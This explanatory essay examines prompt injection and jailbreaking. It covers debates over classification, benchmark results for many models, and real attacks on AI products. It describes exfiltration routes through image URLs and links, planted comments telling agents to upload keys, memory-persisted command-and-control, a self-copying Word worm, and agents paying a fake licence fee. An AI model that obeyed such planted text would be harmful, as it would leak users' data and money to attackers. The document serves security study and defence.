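Treating the two as one threat works much less well for defences outside the model. A common safeguard against planted commands is to ask the user before the assistant sends an email or spends money. This helps when the user is the victim, but a jailbreaker would approve his own request, and so would a customer who has talked a shop's chatbot into an unauthorised discount. A filter for weapons instructions has the opposite limitation, since it would miss a planted command to forward next week's calendar, which doesn't look dangerous. For user approval, the important distinction is between indirect injection and the two attacks in which the user is the attacker, jailbreaking and direct injection.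 The terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" don't mark that distinction.

### Three bugs in an email assistant

Joseph Thacker, in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, accepts that prompt injection is distinct from jailbreaking but doubts that it is usually what needs fixing. Thacker reports security flaws to companies for rewards called bug bounties. He used to treat prompt injection as a bug in its own right, but now thinks that about 95% of the time it is only the way an attack is delivered, and that the vulnerability is what the application lets the model do next.

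He considers an assistant that reads and summarises a user's email. An attacker sends the user a message containing a note addressed to the AI. When the user later asks for a summary of the inbox, which also contains a login code, the assistant reads the note along with everything else.

Suppose the application displays images in its answers. The note contains an instruction to add an image whose web address ends with the text of the summary. When the user's browser tries to load the image, it sends that address, summary included, to the attacker's server. The developer can fix this by asking the user before loading outside images, or by allowing images only from a few trusted sites.

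Suppose instead that the assistant can send email, and the note contains an instruction to mail the summary to the attacker. The fix is to make the user approve every outgoing message. If the assistant can open web pages, the instruction is to visit an address that contains the summary. The safest fix is to remove web access, and the next best is to require the user's approval. A third option, which Thacker sees more and more, is to let the assistant open addresses the user has supplied but none that it composed itself.

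The note is almost the same in all three cases, but closing one route leaves the others open. A company that files all three under "prompt injection" may reject the second and third reports as duplicates of the first. Thacker says this has cost him and his friends money. He asks bug hunters to name the consequence in their reports, for example "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent", and companies to look for the root cause before they merge reports.

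His 95% is an estimate from experience, not a count. Damianakis and Psounis provide some independent support for the general idea. They broke down thirteen publicly disclosed attacks from 2024 to 2026 and found that in many of them the decisive trick was how the text arrived, such as in a hidden comment, or how the data got out, such as through an image address, rather than the wording of the command.

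Even with all three fixes, the assistant still obeys the note. It can't send the summary anywhere, but it can write one that omits a warning from the bank or changes the account number on an invoice. The user asked for the summary and has no reason to distrust it.

Thacker allows an exception for cases roughly like this. He imagines an AI analyst that reads a company's security logs and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. An intruder who can write text into the logs might cause it to ignore the intrusion. The harm is the missing alarm, so the analyst needs no dangerous tool. Only a person who reviewed everything could catch the error, and the company bought the analyst to avoid that review. Thacker agrees that the injection itself is the vulnerability here, and he has no better suggestion than to improve the prompt, the filters and the training, and accept the remaining risk.

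The recruiter's CV fits the same exception. Even if her model has no access to email or the web, the wrong candidate can still get an interview. Thacker's exception may cover 5% of bug reports, because bug hunters look for leaks and takeovers. But many applications are built to make judgements, and for those the exception is the normal case.

### The Pope in a crowd

Daniel Miessler, one of the friends who had argued the point with Thacker, explains in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?* (2025) why he rejects the opposing view. He first gives the best version of that view, an analogy of a hose carrying poisoned water into a garden. The hose delivers the attack, the poison is the attack, and the vulnerability is that the plants can be poisoned.

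Miessler's counterexample is the Pope, who has to walk among thousands of people. A gun or a blowgun would be the attack, but anyone planning the Pope's security would list his closeness to the crowd as a vulnerability, even though his work requires it and nobody can remove it. Miessler thinks an application that has to take in human language is vulnerable in the same way, even if the business accepts the risk. He also worries that people who stop using the word "vulnerability" may not look for defenses. The word might prompt someone to think of a body double for the Pope, or of a new design for models that confuse data with instructions, such as one in which genuine instructions carry a signature.

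Miessler also argues that prompt injection should be treated consistently with SQL injection, because in both a system mistakes a user's input for a command. Nobody calls SQL injection a mere delivery mechanism, and it has its own entry, CWE-89, in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses.

The SQL injection precedent supports Miessler's view less than it seems to. Programmers fix SQL injection in the application, by changing how it passes input to the database so that the database keeps data and commands apart. That resembles Thacker's advice to look for the bug in what the developer built. The precedent supports Miessler only in how it differs from prompt injection, because a developer has no equivalent way to pass input to a language model.

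Neither Thacker nor Miessler thinks a developer can patch injection today, and both would limit the damage. They disagree about who should be working on it. Under Thacker's usage, the report goes to the team that runs the email assistant. Under Miessler's, injection remains a problem for whoever assesses the whole system, and for researchers who might replace the part that fails. Miessler grants that bounty programmes may reasonably insist on a demonstrated attack and its impact, since they exist to deal with specific, urgent flaws, and this removes most of the practical disagreement over bug reports.

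### Why the SQL comparison misleads

David C considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection because of the fix the comparison suggests. Programmers who have fixed SQL injection by sending commands and data separately expect a similar fix for prompt injection, but a language model processes commands and data in the same way. Training it to prefer some instructions, or marking parts of the prompt as data, tries to impose a distinction that the technology doesn't have.

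David C proposes another category, the confused deputy, which is a program with privileges that an attacker tricks it into using on the attacker's behalf. The recruiter's software fits because it has the authority to approve candidates and uses it on behalf of one of them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whose request it is serving. A language model can't reliably check this, so he calls it an "inherently confusable deputy".

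If prompt injection were like SQL injection, a developer could apply the correct fix and move on. Treating the model as a deputy that will always be open to confusion means deciding how much authority to give it. David C passes on a rule from an exchange between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista, that a model reading a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have only the stranger's powers. For systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool. His argument therefore also covers Thacker's log analyst, for which restricting tools does nothing.

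He also draws a warning from the history of SQL injection. People described it in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of websites that mostly had no protection. Better defaults made such attacks rare only after about a decade of breaches. He fears companies are now putting language models into most applications in the same way, but with no complete fix to adopt later.

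### Should researchers report it like a bug or share it like a virus?

Someone who finds a vulnerability customarily tells the vendor privately, and the public hears about it only after the vendor has fixed it. Michael Bargury argues in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* that this procedure does harm when no fix exists. A vendor can block one prompt and announce that it has solved the problem, so customers believe they are safe even though another prompt that works turns up, often the same day.

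Bargury wants people to treat injections like malware. Anyone who runs a general-purpose computer accepts that malicious programs for it will exist. Researchers who find a new one quickly publish its fingerprint so that everyone can look out for it, rather than reporting it privately to Microsoft or Apple as a flaw in the operating system. Bargury wants successful injections made public too, so that buyers can see what an attacker can do with a particular agent. He reserves private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture, which a vendor can correct. He and Thacker agree about those, since all three of Thacker's bugs would qualify.

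The analogy is weak because a planted command has no equivalent of a malicious file's hash. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it lets defenders recognise a malicious program without giving anyone a working copy. To demonstrate a planted command convincingly, a researcher more or less has to show it, and attackers can reword it faster than defenders can update their filters. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases for the same reason. Publication may still be right, but it would help customers choose products more than it would help anyone block attacks.

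When OpenAI released its Atlas browser in October 2025, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, also compared injections to viruses. He suggested that users would need to learn responsible habits, as they did with viruses in the early 2000s. Willison doubted that the average user ever learned such habits. He pointed out that the devices that cope best with malware are phones, whose operating systems tightly restrict what a program may do. The virus comparison therefore supports limiting the deputy's authority.

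### Is it only a con trick?

If a model can be persuaded, prompt injection may just be social engineering (manipulating people through false identities and pressure) aimed at a model instead of a person. One way to test this is to check whether the models that resist scams also resist injections.

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that comes close to this. An agent manages a simulated user's payments, messages, passwords and other affairs, while an attacker, played by GPT-5.4, messages it while posing as someone trustworthy. The attacker can only send messages and can't alter the system prompt or the results of the agent's tools. A typical scam starts with a small request, such as $50 for parking, and works up to a $3,000 deposit for surgery. In a second version of each task, the attacker's messages also include commands telling the agent to disregard its safety rules and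 pay at once.

The researchers measured the attack success rate as the share of tasks in which the agent made an unauthorised transfer or gave away credentials. They read this from the software's logs, so an agent that merely said it had paid didn't count. These are some of the results on the 160 Chinese-language tasks, the only ones on which they tested GPT-6:

| Model | Scam alone | Scam with injection |
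|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with a safety prompt | 0.6% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 36.2% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 48.8% |

Eight of the 11 models did worse when injection was added, and three did better. Without injection, GPT-6 was the hardest model to swindle, losing in 27 of the 160 tasks, but it lost in 68 with injection. Opus 4.6 went from 56 losses to 25. He et al. think that spotting the planted commands made Opus more wary of the rest of the conversation.

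These results show that a model can be good at resisting one of the two threats and poor at resisting the other. They don't quite support the researchers' conclusion that resisting scams and resisting injections are "orthogonal", meaning independent, abilities. Every attack in the second version was still a scam, and the researchers didn't test injection alone. The four models that did worst against plain scams also did worst against the combination, and the two rankings of all 11 models have a correlation of about 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some of that agreement is unavoidable, because both versions contain the scam. Even the Opus result suggests a connection, since noticing the injection apparently helped it recognize the scam.

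The safety prompt results are better evidence that the two need different fixes. Adding protective instructions cut GPT-5.4's losses to scams from 29 tasks to one, but it still lost in 72 tasks when the scams were combined with injection. The same kind of prompt lowered GLM-5's rate from 61.8% to 36.9% against scams alone, but only from 56.2% to 50.0% against the combination. Instructions are a natural defence against deception, but a poor one against text written to override them. The safety prompt also raised GPT-5.4's refusal rate for legitimate requests from 45% to 55%.

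The attacks also caused losses in different ways. Injection made Qwen3-8B give in slightly more often, but its average loss per task dropped from ¥3,536 to ¥891. He and colleagues attribute this to the blunt command skipping the slow escalation a con artist uses to reach large sums, so the agent either pays a little straight away or refuses.

A scam gives the agent false beliefs about the world, and the remedy is to check them, for instance by ringing the relative who is supposedly in hospital. Scams succeeded much more often in tasks where the agent had no honest way to check. An injection makes the agent treat text as having authority it doesn't have, and checking facts doesn't help much with that. In practice attackers combine the two. An attacker who claims in an email to be the user's boss is lying about a fact to gain authority, which is why PIAtlas has social engineering as one of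 its six classes.

### One stage of a longer attack

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, think that "prompt injection" has come to cover too many things, and that what attackers now do with prompts resembles malware. They call it promptware. A kill chain, in computer security, is the sequence of steps that takes an attacker from entry to his objective. Theirs has seven:

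1. Initial access, in which the attacker's text reaches the model. This is prompt injection.
2. Privilege escalation, in which the model agrees to do what it would otherwise refuse. This is jailbreaking.
3. Reconnaissance, in which the prompt has the model find out what files and tools are available.
4. Persistence, in which the instructions survive in a stored document or the assistant's memory.
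5. Command and control, in which the attacker sends new orders to the compromised assistant.
6. Lateral movement, in which the attack spreads to other applications or users.
7. The objective, such as stealing data or money.

An attack can skip stages or merge them. One that appeared in October 2024 reached the command and control stage. A web page planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory to keep checking a page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for new commands. The attacker could then change the commands without reaching the user again.

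Unlike any other classification, this scheme makes the two attacks consecutive steps, but it has to redefine both to do so. Injection is complete once the text is in the prompt, whether or not the model obeys it. Jailbreaking then includes overriding a developer's system prompt as well as safety training. Under this scheme, the recruiter's candidate injected his line by submitting the CV and jailbroke the model when it followed the line, which is far from how most people use the word "jailbreak".

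Brodt and colleagues use the second term broadly in their table of 36 incidents and studies. The table lists a form of privilege escalation for 33 of them but names a role-playing jailbreak in only two. In most of the others, the attacker overrode instructions or got around an approval step or some other control, or the application ran a tool automatically. Few of these attacks had to overcome any training against harmful content. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that injection alone may be enough when the attacker asks for something the model would do anyway, as many attackers do.

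The argument about later stages is stronger. According to the paper's abstract, at least 21 of the 36 cases reached four or more stages. The introduction gives the number as 15, but the table supports the higher figure. Attacks from 2023 covered two or three stages, while several from 2025 and early 2026 covered five. Most of these are demonstrations by researchers, who have good reason to attempt more elaborate attacks than earlier ones, so the trend shows what is possible rather than what criminals usually do.

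Each stage gives defenders another place to intervene. If an assistant can't write to its long-term memory while reading a stranger's web page, a successful injection ends with the conversation. If it can't send messages without approval, it can't infect the next user. Security teams have long contained malware in this way, and little in those later stages is specific to language models. The entry stage is specific to them, because promptware doesn't have to run code as ordinary malware does and needs only a model that reads a sentence and acts on it.

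Containment also works only if the attack has a later stage to block. An intruder who gets the log-analysis model not to report him has already achieved his objective, and so has the candidate once the model approves his CV.

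## How often do attacks succeed in tests?

Published success rates for attacks on recent models range from 0% to above 95%. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 had a 0% success rate in one test and 78.6% in another, because the model was doing a different job in each. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing who was attacking, how many tries they had and what counted as a success.

### Hours and dollars

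The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, measures a model's resistance to jailbreaks by how long its experts take to break it. Xander Davies, whose team does this work, said in a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that the team looks for universal jailbreaks and over two years had broken every model it tried.

The time needed had risen, though. Testers broke one model's safeguards in about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, but needed more than seven hours for a model released six months later. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, and that the second model required a jailbreak nobody had used before. The second attack took about forty times as long, but once found, it worked about as well as the first. The institute expects a novice to need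 far longer than its experts did.

Progress has been uneven. On one model, the team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Companies have built extra classifiers for biology, where they can also block many requests without annoying many honest users. For the same kind of request, jailbreaking one developer's recent model took about 30 minutes, while another developer's took about five hours. Models that anyone can download are the hardest to defend, since an attacker can switch off the classifiers and cheaply train away the refusals. Davies thinks this unevenness explains why a model can look robust in its maker's report while people on Twitter quickly post its toxic answers.

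He calls hours a rough metric. The time needed depends on what the attackers already know, and a jailbreak that took seven hours to invent takes minutes to reuse once someone publishes it. Automation also changes how much an attacker can do in an hour. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

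*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, instead estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack the researchers ran, and the researchers found no universal jailbreak of either model below an estimated $14,000. A more expensive one may exist, but both models did better than any model had against the institute's experts by the end of 2025.

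### Known disguises

Neither hours nor dollars reveal how often an ordinary jailbreak copied from the internet works. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested that on eight freely downloadable systems. They took 264 harmful requests in eleven categories, from defamation to weapons of mass harm, and put each to a system twice, first plainly and then disguised with a known technique. Their measure is the resilience gap:

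RG = NVR<sub>baseline</sub> − NVR<sub>attack</sub>

Across eleven techniques, the share of answers that violated one benchmark's safety standard rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Role-play and ready-made templates were among the most effective techniques.

Almost all of that gap comes from the smaller systems. The three with 31 billion parameters or fewer had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies that the average for the five larger ones was close to zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers to disguised requests than to plain ones. Maple and colleagues don't take this as proof of robustness, because a system may have failed to understand the disguised request, or it may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, including a harmless question disguised the same way. They recommend reading the scores alongside a measure of capability, since a system can also avoid unsafe answers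 by doing nothing.

In this benchmark the attacker sends one message and never reacts to a refusal. Attackers who do react succeed more often. *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested four families of automated attack on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, using 7,826 harmful requests. Disguising a request in a fixed way almost always failed. The strongest attack was a tree search, in which a program writes several versions of a prompt, drops the poor ones and develops the rest. It succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of the requests, or about 900 of them.

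### Planted commands at the command line

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the recent injection tests. The researchers gave agents 40 realistic computing jobs, such as fixing a bug or deploying a system. Each agent worked in a sealed-off environment and could type one command per turn. The researchers planted commands where the agent would come across them during the job, such as in file names, configuration files or program output. In one case, they wrote a comment in a script telling the agent to upload a private key, a credential that can give access to other computers. The 56 attack scenarios also included corrupting data, creating administrator accounts, disabling safeguards and tampering with software packages.

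The team ran 19 models through 41,824 attacks, 26,220 of them with no added defence. On average, 19.6% succeeded according to a language model that read the record of each run, and 15.4% according to a program that checked for traces such as an altered file. The rate for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs, so when an attack failed, the agent had usually continued without refusing.

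The average includes GPT-3.5 Turbo and several small downloadable models as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and nobody choosing an agent today would consider all of them.

Models that took more steps on ordinary jobs tended to fall for more attacks, with a correlation of about 0.50. But within any one model the correlation was about zero, so the spread probably reflects some other difference between the models, rather than longer jobs giving an agent more chances to be fooled.

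Nguyen and colleagues then tested defences on a subset of cases where attacks succeeded especially often. With no defence, 58.2% of attacks succeeded. Classifiers designed to check chat messages for safety lowered the rate to about 44%. A few lines of protective instructions in the prompt cut it to 14.3%, but also made the models less useful, to a degree that varied by model. These instructions may work less well in practice, because the researchers used a catalogue of attacks prepared beforehand and nobody had adjusted them to get around the instructions.

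### When the attacker adapts

Nasr and colleagues examined two defences of the same kind. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model keeps following it. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of injection tests for agents with tools, ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

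Nasr and colleagues used four adaptive methods, each of which repeatedly tries attacks and revises them. The first used the target model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output. The second trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for progress. The third used a genetic algorithm to create new attacks from old ones. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

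One text beat prompt sandwiching, a defence that repeats the user's request, by presenting the attacker's steps as a check that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the request didn't help because the planted command was framed as serving it. Human participants found 178 more ways past prompt sandwiching and 265 past spotlighting. RPO, a jailbreak defence that uses an automatically optimised protective prompt, did no better. Reinforcement learning attacks against it succeeded 98% of the time, and gradient-based attacks 96%.

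Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it would be. They also tested each defence by itself. A 95% success rate under those conditions is strong evidence against a claim of near-perfect protection, but it doesn't predict what a criminal could achieve in an afternoon against several defences at once. The institute's figures in hours and FAR.AI's in dollars are better guides to that.

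In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that expert humans still routinely outdid automated attackers, but that has changed quickly. OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red and tested it against GPT-5.1 on injection scenarios from an earlier study by Dziemian and colleagues. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

### Counting the ways in

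An attack program can achieve a high success rate by reusing one trick everywhere, leaving most other tricks untested. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes an attacker designed to avoid this by working through PIAtlas, the paper's catalogue of injection techniques. For each scenario, a language model writes one injection for each of 132 sub-techniques, then uses a second model's comments to rewrite the ones that fail.

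On AgentDojo, this program successfully attacked Qwen3.6-35B in more than 70% of scenarios. It succeeded with all six classes of technique and more than 90% of the individual techniques, while no rival attacker exceeded 65%. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the toughest target tested, the program's success rate was 20% to 50% higher than its rivals' in relative terms, and it succeeded with 25% to 400% more of the classes.

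Testing a variety of techniques matters because an attacker needs only one that works. Damianakis and Psounis cite results from Google DeepMind in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, with 150 attempts allowed per scenario. When the testers restricted the attacker to one technique, faking the source of the text, the model withstood it in only 36%. The general search had apparently never fully explored that technique, so even an adaptive test can make a model look safer than it is.

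The variety of attacks also matters for training, since developers use successful attacks to harden the next model. Damianakis and Psounis describe an experiment in which researchers added attacks to a model's training, nearly all of which followed two templates. The success rate of attacks from an unfamiliar family then rose slightly, from 25.7% to 30.7%.

AutoPI's attacker has advantages that few real attackers would have. It has access to the user's request and, after each attempt, to what the agent did. Damianakis and Psounis chose these conditions to expose the remaining weaknesses in hardened models, and they say their numbers don't estimate the risk in actual use.

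### What the developers report

Companies publish their own injection results in system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. VentureBeat reported the February 2026 results for Opus 4.6, and its *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* covers the May results for Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's figures as updated in August. The figure for Claude Fable 5, released in June, comes from an analysis of its system card by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026).

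| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, by the 200th attempt | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Browsing, per attempt | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browsing, per attempt | 31.5%, or 0.5% with safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Browsing, per attempt | 5.9% |
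| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct injection by GPT-Red | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection | 3.77% |

Attack success depends heavily on the agent's task. No attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in a constrained coding environment, but attacks usually succeeded eventually when it operated a computer with a screen and mouse. Safeguards around the model can matter even more than the model. They reduced successful attacks on Opus 4.8's browsing by a factor of about sixty, and with safeguards on and reasoning mode off, no attack succeeded in any of 129 environments. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer, safeguards stopped only about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded across 200 attempts.

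These numbers can't be used to rank the companies, because each company chose its own scenarios and attackers. OpenAI's choices have also changed between models. According to VentureBeat, the card for GPT-5.5, published in April 2026, covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. By August OpenAI was reporting results against GPT-Red. TechRepublic notes that the resulting percentages describe OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in a working product.

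OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer runs. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on an injection test run by Gray Swan, an outside security company. Mythos 5 did less well in Anthropic's own injection tests, scoring between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on coding and computer use.

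### A hundred tries

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p on each try, and that the tries are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, so the chance of at least one success is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

With p = 1% and k = 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. If the developer cuts p to 0.1%, the chance falls to about 10%, but an attacker who can automate the attempts can raise it back to 63% by making 1,000 of them, at about ten times the cost.

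Repeated tries at an attack aren't independent in practice, as Gray Swan's test of Claude Opus 4.5 shows. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that very strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each try had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates for ten and a hundred tries would be about 38% and 99%.

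The most likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks never work in 37% of cases, and each try has a 7.5% chance in the other 63%. The average success rate for a single try is then 0.63 × 7.5%, or 4.7%, as Gray Swan found. Ten tries succeed in 34% of cases and a hundred in 63%, which also matches its results. The real pattern is surely less tidy, and a different kind of attack might work in some of the cases where these failed. Still, after a hundred failures, an attacker is probably facing one of the hard cases, so the next try has a much lower chance of success than the 4.7% average.

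Repeating the same text against the same model is a milder version of this problem. A model that has ignored a command fifty times will probably ignore it again, so the formula gives too high a figure. It gives too low a figure when the attacker learns from each failure, as the attackers in Nasr and colleagues' loop did. Outside the laboratory, every failed attempt is also a chance to be caught, as Damianakis and Psounis point out.

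In some newer results, repeated attempts help attackers much less. On another test by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, covering 19 scenarios, single attempts succeeded 0.1% of the time against Mythos Preview, compared with about 18% against Opus 4.6. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the system card, the success rate against Mythos Preview was still near zero after a hundred attempts.

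### Who decides that an attack worked?

Testers now mostly use other language models to score attacks, because tens of thousands of transcripts are too many for people to read. The choice of judge affects the measured success rate. In INFUSE, the model that read the transcripts counted about a quarter more successes than the program that looked for physical traces. Some of those extra successes may be real, because the model could count a run in which the planted text influenced the agent's actions, even if the agent never finished the attacker's task and so left no trace.

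Judges also make mistakes, and Maple and colleagues found that theirs tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. This inflates the totals but distorts the resilience gap less, because the same error affects both of the numbers being subtracted. The study that broke Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of requests used a majority vote of three judging models. The expanded version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), added Claude Fable 5.1 and required at least four of five judges to agree. The stricter rule throws out doubtful successes, so a reader comparing the two versions could mistake a change in judging for a change in the models.

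Even an accurate judge may miss unsafe behaviour if it sees only an agent's final answer. In *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested defences against nine jailbreaks on two small models, examining the agent's planning, memory and use of tools as well as its final answer. A defence could make the answer safe while the earlier steps remained unsafe. This hardly matters for a chatbot, because the user receives only the answer. But an agent may already have sent a harmful email by the time a filter blocks its closing message, and a test that scored only the message would record a successful defence.

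### Are more capable models safer?

More capable models were only slightly better at resisting attacks in a public competition run by the institute and Gray Swan, in which people attacked many models. The institute and Gray Swan compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and found an R² of 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for just under 10% of the variation in robustness. This gives only weak support to an idea Davies recalls from when he started in the field, that smarter models might simply understand what an attacker was up to.

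INFUSE found nearly the same result. Across its models, the correlation between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, was −0.28, or about 0.08 when squared. Neither comparison includes enough models to make the exact figure reliable, but in both tests, one with human attackers and one with prepared attacks, capability explained little of the variation in attack success.

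In one respect, greater capability may make things worse. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents DistractionIF, a test in which a model must translate, edit or otherwise process a text containing three stray remarks that resemble instructions. A typical one is "Output as JSON", left behind by software. To pass, the model must do the job, ignore all three remarks and keep the format intact.

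When the Qwen3 models ran without a reasoning step, the smallest passed 66% of the time and the largest, nearly 400 times its size, passed only 38%. Su and colleagues think that larger models over-interpret the text, treating part of it as the real content and the rest as advice about how to handle it, while small models treat all of it as material to process. They also found that the difference between the probabilities a model assigned to a correct output and a distracted one was smaller in larger models.

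The result is narrower than the phrase "inverse scaling law" in the paper's title suggests. The remarks were harmless leftovers such as "Output as JSON", and a large model might be more suspicious of an attacker's command to upload a password file. The steep decline comes from one family of models, whose largest members also have a different internal design. Those large models did better when they reasoned before answering, but most of the smaller ones did worse. Leading commercial models generally scored higher than the rest. DistractionIF still shows that getting better at following instructions doesn't automatically make a model better at working out which instructions to follow. Larger models also had no consistent advantage in Panthi and colleagues' tests with pasted text.

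The best evidence on the other side is the recent fall in Anthropic's figures in the browser test, from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.9% for Mythos Preview. Capability and robustness improved together in these models, but developers have also been working directly on robustness, so it is hard to say whether one caused the other. OpenAI credits Astra's improvement partly to new safety training, and the institute attributes the differences it sees mostly to the effort companies put into safeguards. FAR.AI's results are consistent with this, since the cost of a jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold among four models that were all leading products at the time.

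Training experiments separate the two causes more cleanly, because they change a model's robustness without changing its size. Guo and colleagues, for example, trained GPT-5-Mini to be much more resistant to adaptive human attackers. Su and colleagues used reinforcement learning to recover up to 15.5% on their own test without weakening the model's general ability to follow instructions.

A more capable model can be easier to jailbreak if its safeguards don't keep up. The UK AI Security Institute gives the example of an attacker who talks to a model in a language or code that the weaker model monitoring the conversation can't read.

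## What harm has prompt injection done outside tests?

Evidence of prompt injection in real use comes in three kinds. Researchers demonstrate attacks on products that people use, normally without harming anyone. Security companies find planted commands on live websites, mostly without knowing whether any model followed them. In a few incidents, an attacker used an injection against a real victim. News reports often fail to distinguish the three, which makes the harm look greater than it is. Only two well-documented incidents are clearly of the last kind, and only one of them involved money, though victims may not have disclosed others.

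### Breaking real products

In July 2026, Willison (2026) described how Ayush Paul got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer to a website. Claude's chat app can draw on memories of earlier conversations and open web pages, so an attacker might try to get Claude to add those memories to a web address and visit it. To prevent this, Anthropic restricted Claude's browsing tool to addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned, but the browsing tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened.

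Paul built a site that showed Claude, but not ordinary visitors, a page claiming that AI assistants had to identify their user. The page had a link for each letter of the alphabet, and each link led to more letters. Claude spelled out the answers one link at a time, and Paul could read them from the list of pages Claude had requested. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages. It paid Paul no bounty, saying it had already found the flaw itself.

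Håkon Måløy's attack on Microsoft's Copilot for Word, published the same month, is the kind of worm that Greshake and colleagues had imagined for email. The attacker hides instructions in a document. When someone uses that document as a source for a new one, Copilot may mistake the instructions for part of the person's request, alter the new document and copy the instructions into it. The new document can then infect others without the original. Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix, but it had no mitigation for the whole class of attack when Måløy published.

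Some attacks reported alongside these aren't strictly prompt injections. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, an assistant that runs as a browser extension. Any other extension could forge a user's click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. Claude for Chrome doesn't check whether a click is real, so the attacker doesn't need to plant any text for the model to obey.

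Failed attacks get less attention than successful ones. Fernando Irarrázaval challenged people to email his AI assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and make it leak a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and nobody succeeded. In Anthropic's tests, however, most attacks on the same model eventually worked when it was operating a computer. Irarrázaval's assistant had a narrower job and explicit rules about email, which probably helped. The result surprised Willison, but he doesn't think it guarantees that a more sophisticated attacker would fail.

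### A three-dollar licence

Demonstrations of prompt injection can't show whether criminals use it. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which drew wide coverage in July 2026, describes two campaigns the company found on live websites. Zscaler sells software that detects web pages containing these attacks.

One site posed as documentation for a Python programming library. Its operator had filled it with search terms so that agents working on coding problems would find it. The site presented a $3 licence as the way to clear an error, in text placed outside the visible page and repeated in data meant for search engines. An agent that paid, either by card or with about 0.0012 ether (a cryptocurrency), would get a fake key. The site made the same offer to human developers.

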